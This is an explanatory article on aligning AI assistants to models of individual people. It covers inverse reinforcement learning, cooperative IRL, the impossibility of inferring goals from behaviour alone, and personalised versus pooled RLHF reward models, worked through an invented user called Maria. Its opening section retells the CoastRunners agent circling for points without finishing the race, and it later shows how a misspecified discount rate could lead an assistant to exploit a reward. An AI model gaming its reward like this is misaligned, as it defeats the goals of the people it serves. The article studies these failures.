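# Aligning AI by modelling individual people's values and reasoning

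## What it means to align an AI to a model of one person

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want, including in situations their builders did not foresee. In one proposal, the AI system keeps a *person model*, a computational model of one particular human that predicts what that person would choose, value or conclude. The system consults this model when deciding something on the person's behalf. The proposal covers systems ranging from an assistant that remembers its user's habits well to a copy of the user's mind running as software.

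*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is how to put values or principles into a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative problem is which values or principles to choose. Person models mostly address the technical problem, because they replace a written list of values with something learned. Somebody still has to decide whether the machine should follow a person's present wishes, her considered wishes, or her own good.

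### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is a ranking of options. A person prefers tea to coffee if she would choose tea when offered both. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. Much of the worry about alignment concerns the gap between what the reward function measures and what people want. Gabriel retells the case of an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles, earning a high score without ever finishing the race.

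Values are harder to define than preferences, and most researchers don't try to define them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for them. Their sample is skewed toward work on preferences, because they gathered papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title.

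Substituting preferences for values still matters for anyone modelling a person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of values. Someone who visits her father every Sunday evidently prefers visiting to staying at home. That preference does not show whether she goes out of affection, duty or guilt, and a helper would need to know which if she could no longer visit on Sundays.

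### What the model can contain

Maria, an invented user, is fifty-four and works full time. An AI assistant pays her bills, answers her letters and arranges care for her father, who is eighty-three, lives alone across town and needs help every morning and evening.

The simplest model Maria's assistant could have of her is a set of predicted choices, such as that she will pay the care agency within the week and turn down a cheaper carer whom her father hasn't met. Such a model can be very accurate without including her reasons. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay urging caution about AI designs that rely on models of people, gives the example of a highly accurate predictor of whether people would approve of a described outcome. The essay distinguishes this approval, which people give with limited information and time to think, from what they actually want upon reflection.

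Alternatively, the model could represent Maria's values as weights on the things she cares about: her father's independence, her savings, her sleep, and staying on good terms with her brother. A reward function is a common way to do this. The weights let the assistant evaluate options that don't appear in a record of her past choices. If the town council offers a kind of day care she has never come across, the assistant can still score it. But the score may be wrong if the list leaves out something that matters. For example, if nobody thought to include her father's dislike of strangers, the day care will look better than it is.

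A more ambitious model would capture how Maria gets from facts to a decision. A *human simulation* is a person model meant to reproduce someone's reasoning as well as their answers. Maria may, for example, ignore every brochure, change her mind as soon as the nurse tells her how often her father has fallen, and decide nothing before calling her brother. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests the difference between predicting answers and predicting reasoning. Participants completed questionnaires and interviews about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Language models then predicted each person's present view and how it would change under a new condition, such as the authorities keeping surveillance footage for only two days. The models predicted present views reasonably well but did worse on the changes. The study is small, with 54 participants, all reporting on their own beliefs,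 but it gives a reason not to assume that a model that predicts someone's answers has also captured their reasoning.

An *emulation* is a simulation detailed enough to behave as the person would in new situations, and in the limit it is a copy of the whole mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define the term more strictly, by mechanism. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which can convincingly copy the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less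 information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, and the same would be true of Maria's letters and bank statements.

Nobody can build an emulation of Maria. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in a whole brain, in any organism. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, nonetheless hypothesizes that aligning an AI to a model of its user leads to emulation. If the AI's decisions depend centrally on querying that model, then as its tasks grow more varied, the model has to predict more and more of the person, until it plausibly becomes a full emulation. The author knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against this hypothesis.

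### How the assistant uses it

The assistant consults the model in a loop, whatever the model contains. Suppose the care agency writes that the six o'clock carer is leaving. It offers Maria's father a visit at half past seven, or one at six for a higher price.

1. The assistant observes Maria: the payments she approves, the drafts she rewrites, the things she tells it outright.
2. It updates the model. Last month she paid extra to keep a carer her father liked, so the estimate of what continuity is worth to her goes up.
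3. It lists the options and queries the model about each one. Would she accept the later visit, pay the higher price, or look for another agency? The model returns a prediction or a score for each, ideally with some measure of how uncertain it is.
4. If one option is well ahead and a mistake would be easy to undo, the assistant acts. Otherwise it asks her. A 95% chance that she would accept the later visit might be enough to book a single evening, and not nearly enough to sign a year's contract.
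5. Maria sees the result. If she objects, her correction goes into the model before the next decision.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a working system of this kind, with a separate written memory for each user. When an instruction comes in, the agent searches the memory for anything relevant. If the instruction is ambiguous and the search turns up nothing, the agent asks a question and stores the reply before it acts. After the action the user may object, and a language model then decides whether the objection contains something worth storing. ("Thank you" does not.)

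In their example, a user called Kate wants a drink. On the first day the agent asks what she likes, learns that it is Coke, and brings one. On the second day it brings Coke again, but Kate is sleepy and explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. On the third day it brings tea, but her taste has since changed to coffee.

Liang and colleagues formalise the task as a series of rounds. At each round *t* the user has a true preference state *M\*ₜ*, which the agent cannot see, and the agent has an estimate of it in memory. A round scores 1 if the agent's action differs from the best action under *M\*ₜ* and 0 if it doesn't, and the aim is to keep the total low. If the estimate has a gap, as on Kate's first day, the agent can ask a question before acting. If an entry is out of date or too general, the agent doesn't ask, because nothing seems unclear to it. Liang and colleagues call this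 state "confidently wrong". They prove that if preferences change and the agent never takes in corrections, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If it updates at the first mistake after each change, the mistakes grow only with the number of changes. The second result assumes that a single correction reveals the right action. That is reasonable for drinks but optimistic for Maria, whose "not like that" under a draft letter to her brother could mean many things.

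### Her choice now, her choice on reflection, and her good

The loop doesn't specify which question the assistant asks the model. Suppose a care home near Maria's flat writes that it has a room available and will hold it for her father until noon on Wednesday. Two years ago, Maria promised him she would never move him into a home.

One possible target is what Maria would choose now. Her record suggests she would turn the room down and pay for more evening visits out of her savings. This is close to aligning with what Gabriel calls revealed preferences, the wants that show in a person's behaviour, although a person model can also draw on what she says. Its advantage is that someone can check it by asking her. Gabriel objects that people often choose what harms them because they lack information, are addicted or discount the future steeply. He adds, following the economist Amartya Sen, that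 people adapt their wants to their circumstances. After years of caring for her father, Maria may have stopped wishing for a free weekend, and an assistant that relies on her behaviour would conclude that she doesn't want one.

Another target is Maria's reflective preferences, meaning what she would choose after more information, time and thought. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* treats the value *U(w)* of a possible world *w* as the verdict a person would reach on *w* after idealised reflection. Given a quiet week, the record of her father's falls and a frank talk with him, Maria might or might not decide to take him into her own flat. No one can observe the answer, because the reflection has not happened. Gabriel points out that anyone who aims at reflective preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. Someone has to choose that filter. Reflection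 also does not rule out bad ends, since a fully informed person who reasons well can still want to harm herself or someone else.

The assistant could also aim at what is good for Maria. She sleeps five hours a night, and her savings will last another fourteen months at the present rate. If only her health and financial security counted, she should probably take the room, even if on reflection she would rather keep her promise and lose the sleep. Gabriel finds more agreement about the core elements of well-being, such as health, security and relationships, than about what it is rational to want. He also notes that something can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to it. The room might suit Maria well but make her father miserable, and a model of Maria includes his interests only to the extent that she cares about them.

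In this case the assistant could refuse the room, prepare her flat or accept the room, and defend any of these as aligned with Maria. A better model of her would not settle which to choose. If the target is what she would do now, the model only needs to predict her choices. If the target is her reflective preferences, it needs to capture something about how she reasons. If the target is her well-being, the right choice depends partly on facts she may not know, such as what broken sleep does to people in their fifties, and even a perfect emulation of her would lack any facts that she lacked.

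### Why model individuals, and where the idea came from

The first argument for person models is that written rules leave out much of what a person wants. *Thoughts on Human Models*, though cautious about such models, concedes that explicit specifications are fragile and usually omit things people care about. Arbital similarly argues that a person's preferences probably have no simple specification, and that if they have one, the person doesn't know it. Maria could not write down what she wants for her father in a way that covers the letter from the care home. People also differ, and two daughters with the same income and the same father could want opposite things. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they read name no specific group whose values an AI should follow. They also found that 53% treat values as static, but this figure is less reliable because their annotators agreed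 on that question only about half the time. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes furthest, rejecting "human values" as a fiction and advocating aligning one AI to one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same diversity. They would align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. On that view, a model of Maria could inform the assistant's work but would not set its aims.

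The idea has roots in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing them out. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what was to his knowledge the first precise goal of this sort that would not obviously end terribly, though he did not think it an adequate solution. By 2019 most practical safety research relied on models of people in some way, and *Thoughts on Human Models* opened a dispute over whether that made AI systems more dangerous. Since 2023 large language models have changed what a model of a person can be in practice. Li and colleagues describe researchers using them to role-play individuals, to stand in for survey respondents, and to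 build digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person and asked to answer as that person.

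## Inferring a person's goals from what they do

Maria's assistant has a record of the bills she pays, the drafts she rewrites and the carers she keeps on. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring, from a record like this, a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and derives behaviour from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes the task as determining which reward function someone is optimising from measurements of her behaviour over time.

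### Rewards that fit the record

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on both. Each move brings a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards the further off they are, so a sequence of moves has a total value of *R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …*. The observer knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, sees what the person does, and has to infer *R*.

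Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, so each choice rules out some reward functions. If Maria pays a higher fee to keep a carer her father likes, the observer can discard every function under which the extra money matters more to her than keeping the carer.

Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, and some of them are useless. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to choose the function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. The assumption that people act optimally is harder to fix, because a single mistake, such as forgetting something or taking the wrong bus, can permanently rule out the true reward function.

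### Noisy choices and Bayes' rule

Later versions of IRL allow for slips. The most common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(*β* · *Q(s, a)*)

Here *Q(s, a)* is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, and *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose a taxi is worth 2 to Maria and a bus 1. With *β* = 0 she chooses at random. With *β* = 1 she takes the taxi 73% of the time, and with *β* = 3 about 95% of the time. Whenever *β* is above 0, the more reward a mistake would lose her, the less often she makes it. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a physics formula of the same form.

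In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined this rule with Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function, and multiplies it by how likely that function makes each observed action:

P(*R* | *a₁, …, aₙ*) ∝ P(*R*) · P(*a₁* | *s₁*, *R*) · … · P(*aₙ* | *sₙ*, *R*)

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives the observer a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single guess.

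### One purchase, two explanations

Maria resolves to give up cake for her health, but two days later she buys a slice. She may value cake more than her health, in which case the resolution was a passing mood. Or she may value her health more but be weak-willed, so that she gives in when cake is within reach. Suppose that an AI assistant, having already accounted for the resolution, gives each explanation a probability of 50%, and that she would buy the cake with probability 0.8 under either one. Seeing her buy it then leaves each explanation at 50%, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for both.

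Afterwards she says she regrets it. Suppose someone who values cake would say this with probability 0.1, and someone who values health but gave in would say it with probability 0.7. Multiplying each by its prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.35. Dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives a 12.5% probability that she values cake and an 87.5% probability that she values health but gave in.

| Explanation | Before | Probability of buying | After the purchase | Probability of voicing regret | After the statement |
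|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values cake | 50% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| She values health but is weak-willed | 50% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.7 | 87.5% |

Further purchases would not have helped, because ten slices in a row are exactly as likely under one explanation as under the other. An assistant with no concept of weak will would do worse. Suppose it could choose only between "she values cake", with a 0.8 probability of a purchase, and "she values health and slips at random", with a 0.2 probability. If it started at 50% for each, one purchase would raise its confidence in the cake explanation to 80%, and ten would raise the odds to about a million to one. Each further purchase would make it more certain of a false conclusion.

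The conclusion in this example depended entirely on Maria's statement of regret, but making that statement is also behaviour and needs its own model. The figures 0.1 and 0.7 rest on an assumption that people who are happy with their cake seldom claim to regret it. But Maria may have been talking to a sister who nags her about her weight. If someone happy with their cake would claim regret to that sister with probability 0.6, the posterior is split 46% to 54%, and the assistant has learned almost nothing from the statement. To get those probabilities right, the assistant needs some account of why Maria says what she says and to whom.

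### A game in which one player knows the goal

A person sometimes speaks for the assistant's benefit, for example so that it will leave cake off the shopping order. Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't account for this, because it assumes she acts as if unobserved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask about the button with the steam symbol. They also note that a robot that copied a human's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

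Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It goes as follows.

1. Chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter *θ*, which stands for what the human wants. The human sees *θ*. The robot knows only the prior from which chance drew it.
2. At each step both players see the current state and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, *R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*, where *aᴴ* is the human's action and *aᴿ* the robot's. Each sees what the other did.
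4. The world moves to a new state, and the players choose again.

Since the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning *θ* and the human gains by revealing it, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs to remember only the current state and its current belief about *θ*.

Their smallest example shows why a person might act against her immediate preference to be understood. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human first makes two items in any mix, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it will infer that she prefers staples and make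 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when *θ* was exactly 0.5.

In a larger test, a simulated human moved across a grid while a robot running standard IRL inferred where the rewards were. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better inferences than expert demonstrations on every measure. The robot also did best when it was set to assume a moderately noisy human. It would have learned nothing if it had assumed random behaviour, and too many reward functions would have predicted the same path if it had assumed perfect behaviour. Because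 the human was simulated, the experiment shows that teaching demonstrations help the robot, but not whether real people teach this way.

Solving the game takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human. Another difficulty is that the game starts with both players sharing a prior over what the human might want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption. He proves that two fully rational agents can still agree, to within *ε* and with probability at least 1 − *δ*, after a number of messages of order *D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²), where *D* is the number of states the task can be in. The *D* term disappears if the agents share a prior, but otherwise it can be enormous.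 If thirty yes-or-no facts bear on her father's care, *D* is over a billion. The bound concerns tasks in general, and a particular task may have structure that lets the agents agree in fewer messages.

In the game, the human also knows *θ* completely. Maria doesn't know whether she wants the room in the care home, so cooperative teaching couldn't convey it to the robot. Where she does know what she wants, the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to her. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* even claims that successful cooperative IRL would end in an emulation.

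### Building biases into the model

The cake example used an assumed probability of weak-willed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) derives such probabilities from a model of how people discount the future. In this model, a reward at delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *d* is measured in days, someone with *k* = 1 takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day arrives she will change her mind and take the $100.

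They distinguish two ways of planning with this bias, using a small map with a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops. A naive planner sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. She did not foresee that, once near the shop, she would prefer a doughnut to a better meal further on. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

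The observer then applies Bayes' rule to whole agents instead of reward functions alone. Each candidate agent has preferences, beliefs about the world (which may be false), a type of planning, a value of *k* and a level of noise. In one case, the observer sees a person make three trips. Two end in doughnuts, and one ends at the café by the long route. A model without the bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts and can explain the third trip only as noise. The model with the bias gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense only for someone avoiding temptation.

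Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, of whom 54% also inferred a preference for the café. This is weak support, because the reported margin of error of seven points either way includes an even split. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, with no background on the traveller. Most of their explanations fell into categories the model could represent, and the three most common matched the model's top three. Like the model, people tended to favour ignorance ("he did not know there was a closer location") or plain preference over temptation. Both experiments measure the model's agreement with onlookers. The travellers were invented, so there was no fact about what they wanted, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

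Evans and colleagues also describe a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict his behaviour very well and still miss what he values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of known biases is only as good as current psychology, and that an omission could spoil the inference. Shah and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019: learn a person's biases from data along with her preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider another kind of ignorance. A person new to a task chooses badly because she hasn't yet found out what works, as Maria presumably did in her first month of arranging care. They model someone who improves over time, for example so that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee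 is possible in other cases.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Learning biases and preferences together has a problem that more data cannot solve. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who sees the person's policy *π* wants to find the pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p(R)* = *π*. They assume the observer knows *π* perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

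A person's behaviour isn't enough to determine her goals. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly her policy. The pairs of planner and reward function that fit her behaviour include three that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

- **A rational planner rewarded for exactly what she did.** In each state the reward is 1 for the action Maria in fact takes and 0 for every other. The planner picks the action with the highest reward. On this account she never makes a mistake, and cake was precisely what she wanted.
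- **An anti-rational planner with the opposite reward.** Her actual action now earns −1 and the others 0, and the planner always picks the worst option available. An assistant that believed this would help her by getting her to do anything except what she does.
- **A fixed planner with no reward.** It outputs her policy whatever reward function it receives, and the reward is zero everywhere. She wants nothing, so there is nothing to help her with.

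All three predict every action perfectly. An observer who cannot rule out any reward function also has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

When many theories fit the same data, the usual advice to scientists is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Given a pair (*p*, *R*), one short extra instruction produces the policy by running the planner on the reward. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three bad explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its length is close to the minimum.

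The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify where Maria goes wrong and by how much, and this information isn't in her policy. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to quantify each effect like this. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices count as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is longer but leave this as a conjecture, since a proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and having one would nearly solve the problem. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish what Maria wants from its exact opposite. If (*p*, *R*) is the true pair, then a planner that first flips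 the sign of its reward, paired with −*R*, gives the same behaviour and takes hardly any more code.

The problem remains if the measure of simplicity counts running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but other bad pairs could split their complexity between planner and reward in any proportion the rule specified.

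People nonetheless judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these "normative assumptions" did not come from observation alone. The noisy-choice rule is one such assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational planner. Their example of a learned planner, from work under review in 2019, assumes that the planner starts out close to noisily rational and that it gets supervised training before it has to infer anything. In practice, then, one can still infer preferences despite the theorem, but one has to state the assumptions used.

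### Small errors in the model of the person

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. The assumption that people behave optimally tolerates none. With the noisy-choice rule, the learned reward function will still have the right optimal policies even if the person doesn't follow the rule, provided that in every state they take the best action more often than any other and take every action at least occasionally. Maria fails this condition if she values her health and buys cake four times out of five, since the action she takes most often isn't the best one. If the assistant needs the right ranking of all policies, the only error the rule can tolerate is a wrong value of *β*.

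Both results require the discount rate to be correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, as they had presumed it would in 2022. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies the same way. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one at all, the error can reach 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of errors about how the world responds to actions.

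An invented example shows how this can happen. We add to Maria's true reward function a bonus of 990 points for arriving at her father's flat and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving one step later. If her discount factor is 0.99 per step, the penalty is worth 990 points on arrival and cancels the bonus. Her behaviour stays the same, so nobody can tell from a record of it whether the extra terms are there. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 points. Each visit then yields a net gain of 10 points, which may exceed everything else in the function, and an assistant planning with that factor could send her in and out of the flat all day. With larger bonuses and penalties, an even smaller difference between the discount factors would have the same effect.

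These results describe the worst case, so the observer may still find a good reward function, though nothing guarantees it. Skalse and Abate point out that excluding strange functions in advance might remove the counterexamples, provided the true reward function stays in. Their measure also ignores how much a person cares, so reversing a preference she barely has counts as a total error. Still, the broader study *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains. These may include choosing a user's drinks but surely not arranging an old man's care.

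### What a model of reasoning adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. In an appendix, they consider what an observer could learn from the steps behind it. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has an unlikely pair of tens, though he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they both show their cards. She may want the money, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot. The reward functions for these goals are exact opposites in this hand, and calling could serve either.

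However, each goal would lead her to call by a different procedure. If she is after money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she is after Bob, she estimates that chance from his confident manner and calls when it is below one half. An observer who could see which calculation she ran would know which goal she had.

Similarly, a model of how Maria decides connects her purchase to facts that a list of her choices doesn't explain, such as her earlier resolution or a detour around the bakery on another day. The assistant can also test the model. If she gives in because the shop is near, she should buy less cake when it is further away, while a person who simply values cake might make the trip.

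The assistant still needs some information from other sources. Reading Alice's procedure works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and nobody has labelled the quantities in a human brain. The observer also has to know which options a person thought she had. If Maria had never heard of day care, the observer can't infer anything about her goals from her failure to choose it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available options were in some cases catastrophic.

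Another problem is deciding which parts of a person's reasoning count as errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating biases as the result of sensible trade-offs by a mind with limited time and computing power, which would at least narrow the range of possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted this idea. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced requires assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

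An assistant that stops ordering cake because of the 87.5% gives Maria's regret more authority than her appetite. Most people would probably agree with that choice. But someone who thought Maria was too hard on herself could accept every number in the example, conclude that her resolution and regret are the bias, and have the assistant order cake again.

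## Learning preferences from comparisons, pooled and individual

Developers of AI systems often learn what people want by showing them two outputs and asking which they prefer, instead of inferring it from their daily lives. A *preference model*, also called a reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score how much people would like an output, including outputs nobody has judged. Developers then train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to produce outputs that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

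### From choices to scores

Suppose Maria's assistant drafts two letters asking the care agency for an earlier visit, and she picks the shorter one. The preference model gives the short draft a score *r(a)* and the long draft a score *r(b)*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into a probability:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r(b)* − *r(a)*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is the noisy-choice rule of inverse reinforcement learning with two options and *β* set to 1.

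The preference model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected). If the model gives the short draft an 80% chance of being chosen, the penalty is 0.22 when Maria picks it and 1.61 when she picks the other.

The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to both drafts' scores changes nothing. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two replies to one prompt score 101 and 100, and two replies to another prompt score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected reply to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the preferred reply to the second. Scores can therefore be used only to compare replies to the same prompt.

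The developers then optimise the AI against the scores. In the usual procedure, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the AI writes a response, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the AI close to a reference model, usually the AI as it was before this stage. The algorithm maximises

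average score − *λ* · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the AI's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the reference model. The larger *λ* is, the less the AI changes.

### What pooling loses

Most preference models learn from everyone's comparisons at once, with no record of who made which. Suppose 100 users each judge the same number of pairs, each containing a short reply and a long one. Sixty users choose the short reply with probability 0.8, and forty choose the long one with probability 0.9. The short reply wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08.

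The pooled model therefore scores short and long replies almost equally, although every user has a strong preference. A model of one of the sixty would score short replies 1.39 higher, and a model of one of the forty would score long ones 2.20 higher. The pooled model predicts 52% of choices correctly, while a correct model for each user would predict 84%. An AI that picked the reply with the higher pooled score would always write short replies, and forty people would get the kind they reject in 90% of comparisons. Recruiting more users in the same proportions wouldn't change the gap between the pooled scores.

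Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who made the comparison or what standard that person had in mind. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons they win against the others.

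Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) names as a known failure of the method. Suppose sixty users rank three drafts A, B, C from best to worst, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. Draft A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Draft B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the model scores B highest. If nobody had written draft C, A would have come first.

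Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Reading about it is only a small inconvenience to them, but poorer students may rely on it to see how they could afford college. A comparison records only which reply someone chose, so the model follows the majority and learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons, however many it has. Users who understood how their choices were pooled would also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

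Their partial remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. In one version of the model, the text of the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on only one half. The lower figure indicated that the data mixed different standards. In another version, they judged each reply by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, this version rated the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary pooled model, but it was slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

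A range of scores can show that users disagree about short replies, but it can't show which kind Maria wants.

### A model for each person

No single person will make enough comparisons to train a large model from scratch, so developers train most of the model on everyone's comparisons and a small part on each user's.

One way is to give each user a vector, a short list of numbers that the preference model takes as input along with the prompt and the reply. Another network computes the vector from the user's past comparisons. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that compressing someone's preferences this much can lose detail, and that language models may struggle to use an input that isn't language.

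Other methods, including *LoRe* (2025) and the one that Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose, learn a set of shared reward functions *φ₁, …, φ_K* and give each user *i* a weight on each of them:

*rᵢ(x, y)* = *wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y)* + … + *wᵢ_Kφ_K(x, y)*

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* the reply. Suppose there are two components, which happen to track brevity and warmth. A curt draft scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a long, friendly one scores 0 and 2. If Maria's weights are 0.9 and 0.3, the curt draft scores 1.8 for her and the friendly one 0.6, so the model predicts a 77% chance that she chooses the curt one. If her brother's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, his chance of choosing it is 23%. The model needs to learn only two numbers about each of them. But it can't represent a preference that isn't a weighted mix of the components, and components learned from data may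 not have meanings as clear as brevity and warmth.

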